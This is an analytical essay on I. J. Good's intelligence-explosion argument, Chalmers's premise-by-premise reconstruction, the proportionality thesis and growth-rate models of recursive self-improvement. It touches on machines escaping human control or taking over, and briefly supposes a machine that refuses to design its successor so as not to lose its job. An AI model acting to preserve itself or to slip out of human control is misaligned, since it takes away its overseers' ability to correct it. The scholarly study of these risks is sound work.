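# The intelligence explosion as an argument for near-limitless optimisation

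## Good's argument and the claim of near-limitless optimisation

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. The British statistician Irving John Good named the process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task also outdoes them at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine better than itself, the better machine can do the same, and human intelligence falls far behind.

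Writers on the future of AI have relied on this reasoning ever since, and many draw a larger conclusion from it than Good did. They picture the process ending in an optimiser that can steer the world towards whatever it aims at about as well as anything could. The near-limit claim, as this report calls it, is that an intelligence explosion ends only at, or close to, the highest possible level of optimisation. The famous paragraph that people usually quote is a poor guide to whether Good's argument supports this claim, because he returned to the idea several times between 1951 and 1970, with different premises and varying caution.

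### The report of 1959

Good worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, where the two discussed intelligent machines and automatic chess players, according to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. Good (1951) wrote in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, while reviewing a book on calculating machines, that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming. Turing remarked in the same year that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes Turing's remark in a timeline of early writings, which also includes the mathematician John von Neumann's 1949 view that automata below a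 "critical size" can only build automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones.

Good (1959) first stated the argument in full in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, which came out of a lecture at IBM. Nearly all of the paper is about nerve cells and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing. On the last page, Good supposes that engineers have a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100,000,000, and use it to design an even better one. He writes that an "explosion" will clearly occur at this point. He predicts that people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and will no longer need to work. He thinks that whether this leads to Utopia or the extermination of the human race will depend on how the machines handle the problem, so the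 important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good does not estimate here how much better the second machine would be or how many rounds of improvement would follow. He explains "good enough" only as being able to design an even better machine, which comes close to assuming the first round.

In the next paragraph, Good adds that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it came near a "critical size". The world would then pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. This doesn't depend on feedback, since it would happen even if no machine ever designed another. Good concluded that people should simulate intelligence on ordinary computers first, to lengthen the transition and give themselves a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years to develop, multiplied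 or divided by one and a half, if it happened within the next hundred years at all.

### From the small lizard to the baby Newton

Three years later, Good tried to explain why engineers who got anywhere near human intelligence would not get stuck there. His chapter *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, in the 1962 collection *The Scientist Speculates*, starts from the history of the brain. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so most of the design work comes well before human-level intelligence. The main problem, he suggests, is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby. After that, "a further small percentage increase in cost" would reach the level of the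 baby Newton "and better". People could then school the machine, explain its own workings to it, and have it design a bigger and much more economical successor.

The step from lizard to baby multiplies the cost several times over, but the step from baby to Newton adds only a few per cent, even though Newton contributed enormously more to physics than most people. If costs follow this pattern, the human level is no natural stopping place for machine builders, who would pass it almost by accident on the same budget that got them there.

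Biology lends this some support. Newton's brain had the same general plan as everybody else's, so nature did not need a new kind of organ to produce him. But this supports the claim only as far as Newton, since nobody has an example of the "and better". The small percentage is a guess, and the time a brain took to evolve may be a bad guide to what a machine would cost.

Good seems to have recognised the difficulty, because he added an endnote to this sentence. There he concedes that a real or artificial brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into "insuperable problems of organisation" and become mentally unbalanced, much as firms and countries can be too large. That would explain why people as a whole are not much more intelligent than they are, and why genius is allied to madness. He then offers explanations he finds more acceptable: geniuses and madmen are often maltreated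 in their youth, the neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals, and the head may be about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy. If only anatomy holds people back, machines would escape the limit, but if large brains are inherently hard to organise, machines would face it too. Elsewhere in the chapter Good notes that machines could communicate with one another far faster than a human committee, which relies on speech, but he does not show that this would be enough to overcome the problems of organisation.

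In Good's account, the baby Newton is followed by an "explosive" development in science, which he defines in another endnote as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He expected great advances month by month in fields such as medicine, with human scientists perhaps in a secondary role. His definition describes the speed of progress but doesn't specify how capable the machines would eventually become.

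Good also raises the possibility of a ceiling, a level of capability that the process cannot pass. In that case, he writes, people may have to settle for machines with only a modicum of intelligence and an immense memory. He expects that such machines would still be fantastically useful. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the work would look uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. The main hope for an explosion in the sciences and arts would then rest on specially bred men and women. Good considers it "odds on" that the ceiling does not exist, and adds that it may exist only until the artificially bred geniuses attack the problem.

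In context, Good's "odds on" seems to be a bet that machines could get past the ceiling he had just described, which is below the level of a gifted human being, rather than that machine intelligence has no upper limit. He offered no odds on a ceiling ten or a thousand times higher, and the endnote on large brains suggests that he had at least thought of one.

The printed chapter ends with a reservation in square brackets by one of the volume's editors, signed "A. Ed." The editor suggests that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The example given, psychical research, is a poor one, because the lack of progress there has a simpler explanation, which is that the phenomena don't exist. But the editor is right that a machine's intelligence does not by itself determine how quickly it can make progress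 on a given problem.

### The passage of 1965

The paper that made the argument famous is mostly about how a brain or a neural network might store and recall meanings. Good had given talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963. He opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass" the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design even better ones. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

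Later writers often drop that last proviso, as Barrat complains. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ends the quotation just before the proviso, with a full stop. The cut makes the passage sound more cheerful, because in the full sentence people do not know how to control the machine and have to hope that it will explain. However, the proviso restricts only the claim about the last invention, not the claim that an explosion would occur or how capable the machines would become.

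Good's machine by definition far surpasses every human being at everything intellectual, so people have been left far behind before any machine designs another. The loop adds "even better machines", but Good does not specify how much better. Suppose the first redesign gains ten points on some scale of intelligence, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on for ever. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but the total gain never exceeds twenty points.

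This version omits the lizard. To explain how people might get the first ultraintelligent machine, Good instead replies to B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person when it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agrees that a machine with ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thinks it "fairly probable" that, if engineers could build one, a machine at double the cost could exhibit ultraintelligence. He gives no argument for the factor of two. He is less confident about this step than about the explosion itself, which he considers unquestionable once an ultraintelligent machine exists.

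Good estimates the machine's value by comparison with John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world C. F. Carter had put at no less than 100,000 million pounds. He suggests that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", but warns that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. In his conclusions, which he presents as mainly his own opinions, he calls it more probable than not that someone will build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. This error has little bearing on the conditional argument, which concerns what happens after such a machine exists, but it is a reason to be careful with his other guesses about cost and difficulty.

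Good later became more pessimistic. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he called for an association to deal with the dangers. In a 1998 biographical note, written when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award, he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over. Barrat, who found the note among papers kept by Good's assistant, treats it as a change of heart about the intelligence explosion. The note shows that Good had changed his mind about whether the outcome would be good, but gives no sign that he had revised his view of how capable the machines would be.

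### What the terms mean

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Good mentions that some people define it as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, but for the explosion argument he needs only a looser notion, success at intellectual activities in general. Superintelligence is the later word for roughly what he called ultraintelligence: a system far more capable than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers set different thresholds for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writes of general intellectual capabilities "far outstripping those of humans", and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, of intelligence far above human levels. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a higher threshold in describing an intelligence explosion, because they compare the machines with humanity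 as a whole, which can do far more than any single person. All these definitions set a minimum, so a superintelligence need not be anywhere near the maximum, if there is one.

An agent optimises when it steers events towards outcomes that rank high by its own goals, and its optimisation power is how strongly it steers. We can measure this by the share of possible outcomes that would have been at least as good for the agent as the one it brought about. If only one of a million combinations opens a safe, someone who opens it at the first attempt has hit a target of one in a million. The measure has a limit here, because even a cleverer agent could gain nothing more once the safe is open.

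In his famous passage, Good discusses intellectual activities and machines that design machines, but he does not describe the machines as optimisers or say what they would be trying to achieve. Elsewhere in the paper, he writes that the "principle of rationality" recommends maximising expected utility, the value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, but that a reasoner must also allow for the resources used in handling information and theorising. A machine whose thinking uses resources will therefore sometimes do best to stop before it finds the best answer.

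In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next. An early version of the idea appears in the IBM report, where Good defines learning as modifying a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to improve. He adds that the method of modifying is itself a procedure, which a system can also learn to improve, "and so on". In the two later texts, he considers a machine that refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that it could improve itself instead, by growing larger or acquiring new equipment, so the loop does not require one machine to replace another. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues strengthen the idea when they restate it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On their account of Good's proposal, machines that have made themselves smarter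 "would spot still further opportunities for improvement". This implies that further improvements will exist as well as that the machines will be skilled enough to find them, a claim that Good's 1965 paragraph does not make.

### Three meanings of "almost no limit"

The claim that an intelligence explosion would produce a nearly unlimited optimiser can mean any of three things, and evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to another.

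The claim of near-limitless optimisation may mean that intelligence has no limit in principle, so that some later round of design will pass any given level. This could happen within a finite time if each generation of machines took half as long as the previous one to produce its successor. If the first took two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, the times would add up to four years, and infinitely many generations would fit into that period. If each were also more intelligent than the last by a fixed percentage, intelligence would pass every finite level before the four years were over. But any fixed limit, such as a finite supply of energy, would break the series. Chalmers (2010), who rebuilt Good's argument premise by premise, assumes that there are physical limits and accepts that the process might then not count as a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

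A more careful version, the near-limit claim in its plain sense, grants that there is a highest level and holds that only physics and logic set it. Chalmers leans some way towards this view, finding "some reason to think" that the process might push speed and intelligence to the limits of the physically possible. But the claim also requires a chain of designers to reach the machines that physics permits. Money might run out first, or the designers might reach a design that none of them can see how to improve. If Good's endnote was right and very large brains become impossible to organise, the process could stop far below the limits set by the laws of energy and signal speed.

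The most modest version says that the ceiling, whatever sets it, is so far above human beings that it makes no practical difference. Chalmers has an argument that seems to support this: human brains are unlikely to be even close to the physical limits, so machines might go far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time. But even a ceiling far above human capacity can make a practical difference, depending on the task. An adult is far beyond a toddler in every intellectual respect, and the limits of the adult's intelligence hardly matter when the two argue about bedtime. Those limits matter very much when the adult tries to forecast the weather two months ahead, and we can't learn whether the adult will succeed by comparing them with the toddler. Anyone who makes the modest claim therefore has to say which tasks they mean.

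Good's 1965 conclusion is weaker than all of these. Machines might, for example, do the work of the best researcher in any field in a tenth of the time, and go through several rounds of redesign until the next improvement would cost more than anybody can pay. They would far surpass human intelligence, but lack of money would stop them well below the limits set by physics, and they would be unable for decades to cure some diseases or solve some mathematical problems. Everything in Good's 1965 paragraph would be true of this world until the money ran out, but the near-limit claim would be false of it on every reading. Ruling out this case requires further premises about how large each gain is and what could end the gains, which Good did not supply.

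## The argument premise by premise

Good's argument of 1965 takes up one short paragraph. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine exists, so it far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine far surpasses every human being at designing machines.
4. So it can design machines better than itself.
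5. So an intelligence explosion follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The first two lines show that the machine is a better designer than any person, but not that it can design something better than itself. Chalmers, in his 2010 reconstruction, fills the gap by adding that human beings designed the machine. If it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine more intelligent than the best they can design, which is at least as intelligent as the machine they have already made. This works if a better designer is one who can eventually produce a better design. But an architect who draws up the same house in half the time is also a better architect, and a machine that surpassed people only in speed could not design a machine better than itself.

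An explosion also takes more than one improvement. To get one, Good has to assume that:

- each better machine can design a better one in its turn, so that the step repeats;
- the gains do not shrink so fast that all of them together come to very little;
- the steps do not take longer and longer;
- no ceiling lies just above the first ultraintelligent machine.

His plural, "even better machines", suggests that he took the repetition for granted. He does not discuss the other three in the paragraph.

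The assumption about time is easy to overlook. Suppose every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer. The 49th machine is then the first to be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. If each machine takes a year to design, reaching the 49th takes 49 years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, reaching the 49th takes more than a thousand years, with almost a century spent on that machine alone.

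The assumptions about gains and ceilings overlap, since machines close to a ceiling can make only small gains. But gains may also shrink far from any ceiling, because each improvement is harder to find than the one before. The process would then level off at a point not set by the laws of physics.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers wanted anyone who rejects the argument to be able to point to the premise they reject. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human being, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his other name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

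1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

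AI++ is very far above human intelligence, but like other thresholds for superintelligence it is only a minimum. There might be a level as far above AI++ as AI++ is above us, and another as far above that. Chalmers's conclusion would be true even if no machine ever reached either level.

For the first premise, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. He also argues from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. In his later reply to critics, he gave the argument from evolution a secondary role, partly because human beings may exist only through extraordinary luck that engineers could not count on repeating.

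The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that designers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, as he points out, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. A learning algorithm would probably be extendible. The method doesn't have to be extendible forever, because AI+ only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and a small improvement on human level might be enough for that.

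Good's loop comes in only with the third premise, and so does nearly everything that bears on how far the process goes.

### The induction and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues for the third premise by mathematical induction, which proves a claim for a whole series by proving it for the first member and showing that if it holds for one member, it holds for the next. He labels the first AI+ as AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, as AI₀, and uses δ for the gain in intelligence from AI₀ to AI₁. Each later system in the series must exceed its creator's intelligence by at least δ. If every system in the series creates a next one, enough of these steps will eventually lead to AI++.

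The induction needs a reason why each system can match the gain that produced it, and the proportionality thesis provides one. This is the premise that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In symbols, let G(a) be the intelligence of system a, and G′(a) the intelligence of the best system that a can create. Then, whenever a is more intelligent than b,

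G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose human designers score 100 for intelligence and the best machine they can create scores 110. The machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, so by the thesis the best machine it can create scores at least 10% higher than 110, which is 121. That machine can create one that scores at least 133.1, and so on.

If the thesis held for all systems, the scores would pass every finite level. Chalmers does not insist on this, and he expects reasonable people to doubt that the thesis holds "all the way to infinity". He needs it to hold only for some class of systems that people can start with, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. He suggests a limit of 100 generations as an example, and a hundred times human intelligence as a possible threshold for AI++. Reaching that threshold would take 49 generations with gains of 10% per generation, or 463 with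 gains of 1%.

### Gains that add up to 21%

Even if every system can build a better one, the chain of systems may never pass some levels of capability. Each improvement can be arbitrarily small, and the chain eventually passes every level only if the gains add up without limit.

Intelligence does not grow without limit if each generation's percentage gain is half the previous one. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, and the total gain comes to about 21% even if the series never ends. If the gain stayed at 10%, the hundredth machine would be roughly 13,800 times as intelligent as the original designers.

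Between these two cases, small differences in the rate of decline have very large effects. Every series in the table starts with a gain of 10%, and the results are multiples of the original designers' intelligence.

| How the gains change | After 100 machines | If the series never ends |
|---|---|---|
| Every gain is 10% | 13,800 | No limit |
| Each gain is 99% as large as the one before | 460 | 17,300 |
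| Each gain is 90% as large as the one before | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Each gain is half as large as the one before | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| The second gain is a half of 10%, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on | 1.67 | No limit |

If each gain is 90% as large as the one before, the machines never reach three times the level of their first designers. If each is 99% as large, they pass a hundred times that level at the 65th machine, which would make them AI++ by Chalmers's example, but they can never exceed 17,300 times that level. In the last row, intelligence eventually passes every level, but it takes more than 600 machines to double and about 60 billion billion to increase a hundredfold, which is too slow to call an explosion. Unlimited growth is therefore neither necessary for superintelligence nor enough to guarantee it in practice.

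In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012) similarly objected that the argument is unsound because a series of exponentially smaller increases "will reach a limit". Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked δ. If δ is 10%, a machine only 5% better than its creator does not count as the next in the series, so the shrinking series stops at AI₁. Chalmers is therefore right that it is no counterexample to the induction. But δ also strengthens the premise that each system will create a next one, which now requires each new system to be better by a fixed minimum. Someone who expects shrinking gains will deny exactly that. Chalmers accepts that this premise is open to question. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles responding to his paper had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that the prospects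 for a full-blown explosion might depend largely on it.

Other statements of the idea allow for the shrinking series. John Danaher (2012), in *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*, defines an intelligence explosion as each AI creating a more intelligent one "up to some limit of intelligence or resources". This definition covers both a process that levels off at 21% above its starting point and one that ends at the limits of physics. Danaher put the probability of AI+ at about 0.75 but declined to give a figure for the explosion, which he thought depended on there being no such limits.

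These percentages require a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. Rescaling can also make the argument succeed too easily. If each new machine counted as one point more intelligent than the last, however slight the difference, no chain would level off, but a machine with a thousand points might be barely better than a person at anything. Chalmers therefore asks for a measure close enough to the ordinary idea of intelligence for a high score to be interesting. The proportionality thesis must also be true on that measure, and he does not offer one that meets both conditions.

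### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers sorts the ways the argument could fail into three groups. Structural obstacles would prevent the gains from continuing. Correlation obstacles would confine the gains to abilities that people care little about. Manifestation obstacles, the defeaters mentioned earlier, would stop systems from using the abilities they have.

The first structural obstacle he considers is that human beings might already be near the upper limit of intelligence. He finds this unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had come close to the limit only recently. People might also be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, but he thinks the arguments for AI and AI+ count against this. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

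The machines might also get stuck on a local peak, a design that no small change improves although much better designs exist elsewhere. Chalmers answers that a design can vary in so many directions that a dead end in all of them at once is less likely. Designers, unlike evolution, can also leap to a distant design that looks promising. He concludes that these methods can get us far beyond ordinary human capacities, but allows that they may never reach some kinds of mind. If the best possible minds are among these, the near-limit claim is false.

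He responds to correlation obstacles by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only one capacity, G, that grows by the proportionality thesis, and another, H, that people care about and that rises whenever G has risen enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. The link can be quite loose. In one of his examples, a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, which would take 73 generations at 10% each instead of 49. But he agrees that which abilities would increase with G is an open question. He finds a link with the capacity to do science more plausible than a link with the capacity to be happy, though good designers who are not happy themselves might be able to create systems that are.

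This version answers critics who doubt that general intelligence exists. It also weakens the case for an all-round optimiser, because each ability now needs its own argument. For example, machines might become a thousand times better at programming but only slightly better at making peace.

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are those involving motivation. People may decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems may see that creating successors is not in their interests. The other defeaters are circumstances such as war, accidents and shortages. He notes that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because they run short of resources such as energy, though he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

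His conclusion applies only absent defeaters, and he counts a shortage of resources as one. It would therefore not be false if the machines levelled off because the next improvement needed more electricity than anyone could supply. He acknowledges in a footnote that resource limits might either prevent systems from using a capacity or show that they never had it. He says the distinction does not matter much for his purposes, but it is very important for working out where the process ends, since shortages of money and energy are among the most likely things to end it.

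In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), the philosopher Jesse Prinz raised a different doubt about defeaters. He objected that the argument "proves both too much and too little", since the same induction, if it worked, would show that a singularity has already happened, which he thought would doom us. As Chalmers reports it, the objection draws on Bostrom's simulation argument. If an intelligence explosion is likely, simulated beings will greatly outnumber all others, so we are probably living in a simulation created by superintelligent beings. They would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them. Prinz added that we may destroy ourselves first, through disease, environmental damage or weapons.

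Chalmers has some sympathy for the simulation argument but disputes that it means our world is doomed. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards. Nobody would be watching most of these worlds, and their creators could take precautions against anything leaking out, so the creators would have little reason to shut the simulations down. He says that ordinary disasters may or may not happen, and he is happy with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

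The answer about simulations is a guess about how beings far more intelligent than us would behave, and so is Prinz's prediction that they would destroy us. The answer about ordinary disasters is sound, but only because the conclusion is conditional. It would not work for a claim about where the process will actually end.

Even if the proportionality thesis fails, Chalmers has another route to something like AI++. He asks us to imagine a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. It need not be more intelligent than they were, because it could be a large number of AI systems running very fast. Chalmers compares the gap between this being and us to the gap between a human and a dog, if not quite a human and a mouse. The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009), criticising a talk in which he had presented the argument,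 objected that people can already build machines that are much faster than the human mind but nowhere near intelligent. This is a good reason not to expect AI from speed alone, but the Manhattan Project example starts with systems that are already as clever as geniuses. The example makes a strong case that machines could do far more than people without further progress in the design of minds. It doesn't support the near-limit claim, because these systems never get better at thinking.

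### Turing and the average person

The argument therefore depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers supports in two ways. He expects that a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence would lead to "all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs", and so to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. He also observes that relatively small differences in design ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

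In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) regards the expectation of breakthroughs as a restatement of the thesis, which leaves only the comparison with Turing to support it. He has two objections to that comparison.

The comparison covers only the start of computing. Greater ability may have brought a more than proportionate improvement then, but that is when one would most expect it, because nobody had yet used up the easy discoveries or run into shortages. A sceptic can accept that the thesis was true in Turing's day and deny that it will stay true through a long series of redesigns. Chalmers doesn't need it to stay true for ever, but if each gain is about 10%, he needs it to hold for dozens of generations, none of which would be working in conditions like those of the 1940s.

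Thorstad also objects that the example treats intelligence and the ability to design as interchangeable. He suggests that Turing was far better at designing intelligent systems than many people of his time who surpassed him in intelligence. If so, the more intelligent of two humans is not always the better designer, and a more intelligent machine might not be a better designer either.

Chalmers can try to avoid this by using the version of his argument in which G is design ability throughout. Thorstad replies that the example then fails for two reasons. It isn't obvious that the systems Turing designed could design anything, so the example can't show that design ability passes from designer to product. It also isn't obvious that Turing's advantage over the average person was small, and what he designed might well be evidence that it was very large.

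One favourable case cannot support a claim about dozens of generations, however we rate Turing's intelligence. We also cannot tell from this case whether the gain was proportionate or fell short, because nobody knows by what percentage Turing's ability exceeded the average, or how many times better designing a computer is than designing nothing of importance.

Designing something new also takes more than ability. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) doubts that the inventiveness behind better machines is a single capacity, or even a capacity at all. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after encountering earlier theories of evolution, studying the many species of the tropics and reading Malthus. If invention depends this much on experience, a designer who is 10% more intelligent but has the same experience may not get 10% further. Machines could read everything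 people have written, but they would still have to make any observations that nobody has yet made.

A parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley shows how much depends on the thesis. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would believe the conclusion. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and he suspects that the brain's capacity would eventually bring diminishing returns. A defender of Good can reply that teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have, while designers of machines can also change the hardware. This difference removes one cause of diminishing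 returns, but the form of the argument doesn't establish whether machines would face others.

### The premise that the near-limit claim adds

At full strength, the proportionality thesis would prove more than the near-limit claim. If each machine could always build one 10% better, intelligence would rise without end, with no highest level to approach. If there is a highest level, the thesis must fail at some point, because a machine at 95% of the maximum cannot build one that is 10% better. Chalmers avoids this problem by requiring the thesis only as far as AI++, but someone who holds the near-limit claim must assume it beyond that point.

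The argument also needs the premise that, at every level until the maximum is close, the machines can and do build better successors with the money, energy and time they actually have. The gains must also remain large enough for the process to continue to that point. Proportionality, or something close to it, would have to hold until the machines were near the maximum.

If the maximum is a million times human intelligence and each generation gains 10%, the chain reaches a hundred times human intelligence after 49 generations and the maximum after 145. The further premise therefore has to cover 96 generations that Chalmers's argument does not. The near-limit claim must also drop the qualification "absent defeaters", since it is about where the process ends and a defeater would end it early. If each generation had a 1% chance of being the last for any reason, such as a shortage, a war or a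 decision to stop, the chain would have about a 61% chance of getting through 49 generations and a 23% chance of getting through 145.

Chalmers's point that humans are probably far below the physical limits on intelligence is a good reason to think there is room for superintelligence. It does not make the near-limit claim easier to defend, because the higher those limits are, the more generations of machines have to succeed before one comes close to them.

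## When feedback produces explosive growth

Chalmers's chain of machines counts generations and has no clock. To find out how fast the gains come, people who model an intelligence explosion usually write down a differential equation, which gives the speed at which a quantity changes. The most common one is

dA/dt = kA^p.

A is some measure of the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. Whenever A doubles, dA/dt is multiplied by 2^p.

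If p is 0, there is no feedback, and A rises by the same amount every year in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, better systems do make faster progress, but less than in proportion. The curve bends upwards, yet each doubling takes longer than the one before. At p = 1 every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. Above 1 each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed factor, so the times add up to a finite total. The curve becomes a vertical wall at some date, and A passes every finite level before then. Mathematicians call this a singularity. (With p below 0, every gain slows the next, although progress never quite stops.)

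The table compares processes whose first doubling takes one year.

| p | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long as the last | 1,023 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 13.9 years | Never |
| 1 | The same time | 10 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 7% less time | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | 29% less time | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
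| 2 | Half as long | Just under 2 years | 2 years |

There is also a formula for the last column. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if capability starts at A₀ and always grows at least as fast as kA^p, with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than A₀^(1−p)/(k(p−1)). The constant k matters as much as the exponent. A process with p = 2 whose first doubling took a thousand years would reach infinity after two thousand, too slowly for anyone alive at the start to notice an explosion.

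Exponential growth need not be explosive either. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, points out that a savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. For this reason, most models of an intelligence explosion have p above 1.

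### Where the exponent comes from

We could simply guess a value for p, but recent models derive it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the derivation. Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity.

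The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort and the need to coordinate when researchers work at the same time. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number raises the pace of progress by only 52%. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology then takes 41% longer than the one before. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to population growth, which increased the number of researchers.

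AI changes this if it can do the research. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. The research labour is then L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C is fixed, everything in front of A is a constant, and p = 1 + λ − β. Better software still makes the next improvement harder to find, which subtracts β from the exponent, but it also enlarges the workforce, which adds λ.

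So p is above 1 exactly when the returns ratio r, defined as λ/β, is above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025) build their forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on this ratio. Davidson explains it elsewhere as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The two descriptions agree because, in Jones's equation, when research effort grows steadily, technology grows λ/β times as fast as that effort.

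For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1, and each doubling takes slightly less time than the last. If β is 0.8, r is 0.75 and p is 0.8, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The value of r alone does not determine how sharply growth accelerates. When r is 2, p is 1.3 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, but 1.1 if λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1.

Research also takes computing power for experiments, which doesn't grow with the software if the supply of chips is fixed. Davidson and Houlden therefore give labour a weight α below 1, and their ratio becomes λα/β. In the first example, a weight of 0.7 would lower r from 1.2 to 0.84 and turn acceleration into slowdown. The estimates of r are close enough to 1 that corrections of this size matter.

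Ord points out that this derivation describes an "efficiency explosion", in which the same chips run more and more workers of human ability, rather than an increase in intelligence. He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, since the workers could also make their successors smarter. But the derivation does not model the process Good described, in which each machine is more intelligent than its designer.

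### Bostrom's eighteen months and Solomonoff's four years

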